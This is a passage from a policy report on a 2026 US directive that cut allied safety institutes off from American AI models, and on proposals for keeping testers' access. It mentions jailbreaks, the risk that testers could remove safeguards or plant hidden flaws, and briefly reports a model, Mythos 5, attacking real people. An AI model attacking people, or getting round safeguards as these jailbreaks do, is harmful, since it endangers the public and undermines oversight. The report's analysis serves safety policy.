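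In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, he did not get even an informal guarantee of future access to American chips and models, which was his main request.

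Talks continued in July, when an EU delegation visited the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesperson ruled out bargaining over EU laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Some governments made safety agreements with OpenAI instead. On 17 June, five days after the directive, South Korea announced that its institute would work with OpenAI on methods for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information on tests suited to the Korean language and society. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) says the company already had agreements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan's was less than three weeks old. South Korea and OpenAI had presumably started negotiating before the directive, and South Korea went ahead with the agreement afterward.

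Such agreements can give a small institute technical help and a contact to call when it finds a flaw, but they cannot guarantee access to a model. Britain's agreement did not prevent the White House's "US first" request in September, and Japan's agreement with Anthropic did not exempt Japanese users from the June directive.

| Date in 2026 | What allies did | Did the June directive cause it? |
|---|---|---|
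| 3 June | EU technology sovereignty package | No |
| By 9 June | British companies back Lumen Sovereign | No, but supporters later cited the shutdown |
| 17 June | South Korea's agreement with OpenAI | Probably not |
| 23 June | EU joins Pax Silica | No |
| 16 July | South Korea announces a cybersecurity model | Probably in part |
| 8 September | South Korea plans a 4.7 trillion won frontier programme | In part; its older project was also in doubt |
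| 13 October | Britain and Canada renew their partnership | Unclear; it builds on a 2024 agreement |
| 24 October | Britain funds testing and domestic AI | Perhaps in part; ministers gave many reasons |
| 30 October | Canada and the EU form an alliance | At most in small part |

### Did separate deals divide the allies?

Pax Silica and the Paris declaration have not divided the EU as the 2025 chip tiers did. Finland and two other members joined Pax Silica early, but they got no known guarantee of access to American models, so joining did not put them ahead of countries such as Poland and Portugal. The EU then joined as a whole. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the Paris declaration separately, but it gives them no privileged access, and the other 24 members can sign too.

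Company agreements with individual governments could cause more trouble. IANS lists four governments as OpenAI's partners, none of them in the EU. If OpenAI made its next agreement with Germany alone, German testers might see models before the AI Office did, and Germany would have less reason to press for access on behalf of all 27 members. Outside the EU, such agreements already favour allies with an established safety institute. That is a sensible way to choose testing partners, but a country without an institute could end up with neither early access nor a contact at the company.

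### Is the "kill switch" a real danger?

Europeans who fear that Washington could suddenly cut off their access to technology often call this power a "kill switch". *Get over your X*, by the European think tank ECFR, describes a hypothetical executive order in November 2026 that lets President Trump cut foreign users off from American cloud services, AI and military software. In this scenario, he cites European digital rules and taxes as a threat to American security.

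Reiners considers such fears overblown. In his view, the June directive was a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, and the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. He argues that it could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. He adds that the fear is damaging because it turns Europeans away from American AI when Washington wants their help against China.

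He is probably right about the motive in June, since no American official is known to have demanded anything from Europe in return for lifting the ban. His argument about cost is weaker. A future ban could begin like the partial return of 26 June, with approved American organisations using the model and allies shut out. That would cost American companies much less.

In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Giambertoni is more sympathetic to the Europeans. She calls their scepticism about dependence on the United States "neither irrational nor hostile" and sees it as a response to an imbalance that has built up over time. Hers seems the better argument where safety is concerned, because a British tester who loses access to a model for 18 days loses the same work whether the US government meant to punish Britain or panicked.

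The two authors may not disagree much on policy, because Reiners also wants Washington to guarantee access. He complains that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, dismissed European plans for technological sovereignty without discussing why Europeans want it. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a US government programme, running since 2025, to export the whole range of American AI products so that other countries do not turn to US rivals. The government is asking allies to depend on products that it has shown it can withdraw.

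A company's promise offers limited protection. RUSI notes that Microsoft pledged in 2025 to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European services. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but Anthropic had to comply with the June directive within hours.

### What hedging does to safety work

A domestic model would give allied testers full access to the weights, which American developers rarely offer. South Korea's institute could retrain a Korean model, watch its internal activity and publish the results without Washington's approval. Its staff could later use the skills they learned on American models. But the Korean model would be less capable, so they might never see the behaviour that worries testers most, such as Mythos 5's attack on real people in July. They might also hesitate to publish bad results about a model in which their government had invested 4.7 trillion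 won.

Britain's support for domestic AI companies, a hedge against losing access, has not taken money from testing. UK AISI's budget is growing faster than the fund for those companies. The risk to safety work is greater in South Korea, because a safety institute would like to hire the same engineers who can train a frontier model. The new programme starts only in March 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will draw them away from safety work.

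More partnerships could also lead to several different standards. By November, Canada had promised to work on evaluation or standards with Britain, the EU and the other Paris signatories, as well as in the Network. If each partner wanted a different kind of test report, Canada's small institute could spend much of its time rewriting the same findings. The Paris signatories tried to avoid this by promising to build on existing frameworks and by giving the Network a role in making results comparable. Mutual recognition between Canada and the EU would also help, provided they accept tests based on the guidance the Network has already agreed.

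Neither this spending nor opinion polls would show whether allied institutes have become less willing to share findings with Washington. Polls can measure how much the public or officials trust American technology suppliers, but only a few people in each institute decide what to send to CAISI. They may keep sending findings even if most of their compatriots want to stop buying American software.

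Some users may turn to Chinese open-weight models instead of waiting for a domestic one. Reiners thinks these may prove irresistible because they perform comparably to American models and cost much less to run. The lower price alone would attract some users even if the United States had never restricted a model. However, the Chinese models may be weaker at some tasks. When Japan's institute tested how well models could develop attack code, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to 日本時事新聞. A ministry that used GLM-5.2 to check its own software might miss weaknesses that a better model would find.

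Fixes would also take longer to reach users, because a hospital in Lisbon that runs a downloaded model has to install each new version itself. A tester who finds a jailbreak would have to warn the hospital as well as the Chinese developer.

A country can use Chinese models and still take part in joint safety work. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's institute has still led or co-led all three of the Network's joint tests.

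## Can access be restricted without losing safety cooperation?

The United States could probably restrict access to its most capable models and keep most of its safety cooperation with allies if a few allied government testers could keep working when other foreign users lost access. Several proposals would help, but most were designed for normal times, and only some would work in an emergency lasting hours.

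### How many testers are enough?

Each extra tester might find a flaw that the others missed, but might also leak something. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each tester has a 30% chance of finding a particular serious flaw and a 1% chance of letting an outsider gain access to the model, and that all these chances are independent.

| Testers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of at least one leak |
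|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 26% |

The first few testers bring most of the benefit, while the risk of a leak keeps rising as more are added. Going from ten testers to thirty adds less than three percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, but 16 points to the chance of a leak.

The number of testers matters less than how different they are and what could be stolen from each one. Ten institutes that run the same English-language tests will tend to miss the same flaws, so one tester working in Kiswahili could add more than several who repeat the standard tests. Stolen weights are a more lasting problem than a stolen password, because a developer can cancel the password but nobody can recall the weights.

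### A separate right for government testers

The most direct way to preserve access would be to exempt named staff at allied safety institutes when the US bars foreign customers from using a model. British officials sought an exemption during the June ban, and Chatham House's argument against shutting out foreign institutes also supports one.

US export rules already contain a licence exception for some exports to the government agencies of cooperating countries. A similar exception for safety testing would have to apply even when BIS imposed a control by letter, or the next letter could override it. The developer would also need to keep a separate service running for testers. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in June, but it would have known who the testers at UK AISI were. Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June applied to a list of named organisations, so adding an allied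 institute would have been easy.

American officials could object that an allied safety institute might share a model that excels at hacking with its government's intelligence agencies. The developer could record every request to prevent this, but it would then see the institute's secret test questions. One compromise would be for the developer to routinely check only who used the model, when and how heavily, and to open the full record only if something looked wrong.

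The exemption would also apply only to US export controls. A developer could still refuse the institute access, and Britain lost early access in September after a White House request that involved no export control.

### Secure facilities and graded access

If testers are denied access for fear of leaks, better security should allow more of them to take part. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out how this could work. The RUSI report, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including some from frontier developers.

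Testers can have three levels of access to an AI model. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send requests to the model and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and may let the tester retrain it on chosen examples. "White-box" access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's records.

Hurel and colleagues then rate the dangers of each kind of access. For sending requests, the only high risk is jailbreaks, and the risk that someone uses the answers to train a copy of the model is medium. Reading the model's internals carries a high risk of theft. Changing them is the most dangerous, because a tester could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Hurel and colleagues base these ratings on expert judgement and call them indicative.

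The precautions depend on the danger. If testers need to work with a model's weights, the developer can provide a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where they can run experiments but cannot copy the model out. Passwords can expire when the test ends. Developers and testers can agree to vet staff, review records of each session and destroy data afterwards. Contracts can require testers to tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours of finding it.

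In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model without technical limits on what they could do with it. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting the researchers was not enough to prevent the leak. They could have done much of the same work in an enclave without holding a copy.

The framework covers private testing companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. UK AISI could adopt most of it, because a stolen password is equally dangerous whichever tester it was stolen from. The EU's AI Office would find it harder to adopt, because a regulator may have to keep evidence that the contract requires ordinary testers to destroy.

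An enclave would also do little to increase an ally's confidence in Washington. If it runs on American servers, the US government can order the developer to close it as quickly as it closed Fable 5, although the government would have much less reason to do so.

### Published criteria, notice and appeal

Allies also need to know when they might lose access. The Commerce Department could address RUSI's objection to secret criteria by publishing a list of the abilities that would lead it to restrict a model. It could also warn allied governments before it acted, consult them about the scope of the restriction and let those affected appeal. An ally might still lose access to a model, but it could plan for the loss and check whether Washington had followed its own rules.

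Notice would be the smallest change, and the safety institutes' delegates in Seoul asked for it in July. An appeal would be a bigger one. Under BIS rules, anyone directly harmed by one of the bureau's administrative actions can appeal, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual laws on public comment and court review. An allied government would have more confidence in a panel drawn from several departments, especially if it had to give reasons for its decisions.

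US officials would say that they cannot hold a consultation while attackers are exploiting a flaw. That is a good argument against always consulting first, but officials could still publish criteria long before an emergency and hear appeals once the immediate danger has passed.

Developers have reasons both to support and to oppose published rules. RUSI points out that each company now negotiates alone with Washington, and that a shared standard would give companies a stronger basis for resisting pressure. But being a trusted partner of the US government can be worth a lot of money, so a company that expects to win that status may prefer a private deal.

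### Trusted partners at the G7

At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in June 2026, soon after Anthropic switched off its models, several delegates proposed to Lutnick a scheme to give a limited number of trusted partners access to American frontier models, according to diplomats cited by Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. These partners would have been exempt from the ban on foreign nationals.

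Giving allies access to US AI models appealed to Washington because they could build better defences against hackers from rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the summit that both sides had an interest in people and companies being able to use the best models safely. The leaders promised closer cooperation on AI in a joint statement, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), but no finished scheme is publicly known.

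One diplomat said that the partners could be countries or companies, and the choice would greatly affect safety work. If Washington approved companies, a British bank could keep access to a model after UK AISI had lost it. If it approved countries, each government could give its own testers priority, but Washington would have to trust that government to choose and supervise the other users.

Chatham House warns that a scheme for only certain countries will increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without. A G7-only scheme, for example, would leave out Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the Network of safety institutes. Singapore is one of the Network's most active testers.

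Washington could reduce this problem by publishing conditions that any country could meet, such as secure facilities for testers and penalties for passing on access. Countries outside the scheme would then have something to work towards, as Spain and Australia did when they wanted better access to American technology in the 1980s. Countries with small budgets would still struggle. Kenya, for example, might need help to build a secure facility, or permission to use someone else's.

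### AUKUS as a working precedent

Australia and Britain already have privileged access to weapons technology through their AUKUS pact with the United States. Since 1 September 2024, approved companies and government bodies in the three countries have been able to exchange many items covered by US arms-export rules without a licence. Congress had required the State Department to certify beforehand that the two allies' export controls were comparable to American ones. The department was not ready to do so in April 2024, but it certified both countries that August.

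Australia had to change its law more. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 created three offences, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Without a permit, people in Australia may no longer give controlled technology to certain foreigners inside the country, pass on certain Australian-exported items from one foreign country to another, or provide certain defence services abroad. The first offence closely resembles the American deemed-export rule. For example, a university in Sydney might now need a permit before letting a foreign staff member see a controlled design.

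Australian researchers feared that the law would hamper their work with the rest of the world. The government responded by exempting fundamental research and easing the rules for 25 other countries, including Canada, Japan and South Korea but not Singapore. Australia therefore had to sort other countries into tiers to gain entry to the favoured American tier. If Britain had to do the same for AI, UK AISI might need permission to show a Kenyan colleague how it had broken a model's safeguard.

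Britain changed its rules less. Its National Security Act of 2023 had already strengthened the penalties for passing protected information to foreign powers. The government added a general licence for British exports to approved users in the other two countries.

The United States kept a list of technologies that still need a licence. The list includes much missile technology and some submarine technology, although submarines are the pact's main project. A similar list for AI could let allied testers use a model freely while still requiring a licence for its weights.

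Allies outside the exemption have mostly sought a role in AUKUS. Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have discussed joining its work on advanced technology, though this would not by itself give them the exemption. France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra in 2021, but it did so because it had lost a submarine contract to the new pact, and the exemption began only three years later. AUKUS is therefore not clear evidence that giving some allies easier access to arms drives others away. However, those other allies could still buy American weapons under licence, whereas a country outside an AI tier might get no access.

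AUKUS is also a discouraging precedent. The exemption came three years after the pact, and Anthropic released several generations of Claude in less time. The exemption also gives no permanent right, because the State Department may temporarily suspend any of its arms-export rules for reasons of security or foreign policy.

### The EU's July plan

The EU set out its own approach on 7 July, six days after Fable 5 returned, in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan promises a "Blueprint" explaining how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The Blueprint would list security conditions and criteria for ministries, power companies, researchers and others, and create a single process for eligible organisations. Developers would also be encouraged to tell the EU early about planned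 access programmes.

The Blueprint is meant to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states. It planned to finish the Blueprint by the end of 2026 and does not appear to have published it by early December.

The plan also calls for ENISA and the Commission's research centre to run a secure platform where public bodies and companies can test models for cyber defence. Participants must bring their own access keys, so the platform could not keep a model available to them after its developer cut them off. The Commission also wants an EU body to evaluate the most capable models before release, starting in 2027.

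The Blueprint's obvious weakness is that the EU cannot make Washington or a developer follow it. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, the plan contains nine measures and no new legislation. The Commission says the Blueprint will create no new duties for developers. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that critics saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork.

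Under the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have the model withdrawn from the EU market. But companies dispute whether the rules apply before a model goes on sale, and Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred testing by UK AISI because it has no such enforcement powers.

The planned EU evaluation body is supposed to be separate from enforcement, which might make developers more willing to work with it. They could still worry, because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports from outside testers. In principle this includes British reports, so signatories gain less than they might hope by avoiding European testers.

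The Blueprint could be useful even without legal force. If European organisations met a common security standard, the US government would find it harder to claim that it could not tell safe users from risky ones. This argument would be strongest for ENISA and national cyber agencies, and weakest for hundreds of private companies.

### A transatlantic working group

The German Marshall Fund proposes a working group on frontier AI in which the United States and Europe could settle disputes over export controls before they grow. It would build on the two sides' 2025 promise to negotiate mutual recognition in cybersecurity, and on existing groups such as Pax Silica. The working group is meant mainly to build political trust by giving allies a regular place to learn about American concerns and raise their own.

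The German Marshall Fund considers the older export-control bodies unsuitable because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. A smaller group could move faster. The think tank also reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called at the G7 summit for a US-led coalition with binding rules, including rules on access to advanced models.

Past consultation between allies gives some reason for doubt. The United States consulted its allies for months before the pipeline sanctions of 1982 and then acted alone. A new group could also lapse, as the EU-US Trade and Technology Council seems to have done. The council was set up in 2021 and worked on AI among other subjects, but it last met at ministerial level in April 2024, and the Trump administration is not known to have revived it.

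The German Marshall Fund's best reply is that Washington needs its allies. The chip industry depends on the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, so American controls on AI will work badly without them. This gives the allies some bargaining power, but it works slowly. The Dutch government could not have used its influence over chip-making machines to regain access to Fable 5 in an afternoon. A group limited to the US and Europe would also exclude Japan and South Korea, two of the countries the argument relies on.

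### A serious flaw on day four

Suppose an American developer releases a model on a Monday. On Thursday evening, a security company finds a jailbreak that lets almost anyone use the model to break into hospital networks. Unlike the flaw reported in June, this jailbreak gives attackers a capability that other models do not. At 9 am on Friday, the White House decides that all foreign use must stop by noon.

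| Safeguard | By noon on Friday | Over the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for government testers | Works if it covers emergency orders and the developer keeps a separate service running | Allied testers check the repair |
| Secure facility | Works, unless the order closes it too | Testers can study the flaw in depth |
| Published criteria | Officials can compare the flaw with them | Allies can judge whether the order was justified |
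| Notice | Possible, if Washington already has a list of contacts | Allies learn how long the ban may last |
| Consultation and appeal | Too slow | Could narrow or end the order |
| Trusted-partner scheme | Depends on whether its terms allow an emergency halt | Partners might return before other users |
| EU Blueprint | Could help users switch to other models, but not keep this one | Joint purchase of a substitute, if one exists |
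| Transatlantic working group | Too slow, unless it has an emergency line | Could review what happened |

Only the tester exemption and the secure facility would keep anyone abroad working on the model that Friday, and both would have to be in place beforehand. They would be stronger together because the exemption would give the testers a legal right to continue, while the facility would let the developer cut off everyone else and know who was still connected.

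Allied testers could check whether the jailbreak also worked in French or Japanese, look for variations, and test the repair before the model returned, which UK AISI could not do in June. Using the invented numbers above, three teams would be about twice as likely as one to notice a remaining flaw. Thirty teams would add more risk than the emergency justified.

Ordinary users are a harder case. A hospital in Lisbon might use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, but someone who stole its password could use the same jailbreak from its account. A trusted-partner scheme should therefore allow a short emergency halt to access for hospitals and companies, even in the closest allies.

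The reason for applying the halt only to foreigners is less clear, because a criminal in Ohio could use the jailbreak as easily as one in Portugal. If the danger is the flaw, the safer order would suspend the affected functions for all customers and let approved testers keep their access. A ban by nationality makes more sense when officials have evidence that a particular foreign government is about to exploit the flaw, and even then it need not cover a tester in a supervised facility.

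Warning thousands of people that access will end at noon could tip off some who want to use the jailbreak before then. The US government could instead call one duty officer in each allied government at 10 am and name the model and the deadline, without explaining how the jailbreak works. Ministries would then have two hours to switch models.

The emergency order could also have a time limit, which the June directive lacked. It could lapse after seven days unless the Commerce Department published its reasons and consulted allied governments. Officials could still act within hours, but they could not leave allies without an explanation for weeks.

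Even these safeguards would not cover an informal request. If the White House phoned a developer and asked it to disconnect British testers, an exemption from export controls would not help, because no export control would be in force. Allies would need a separate written promise from Washington not to make such requests, and developers would have to know about it.
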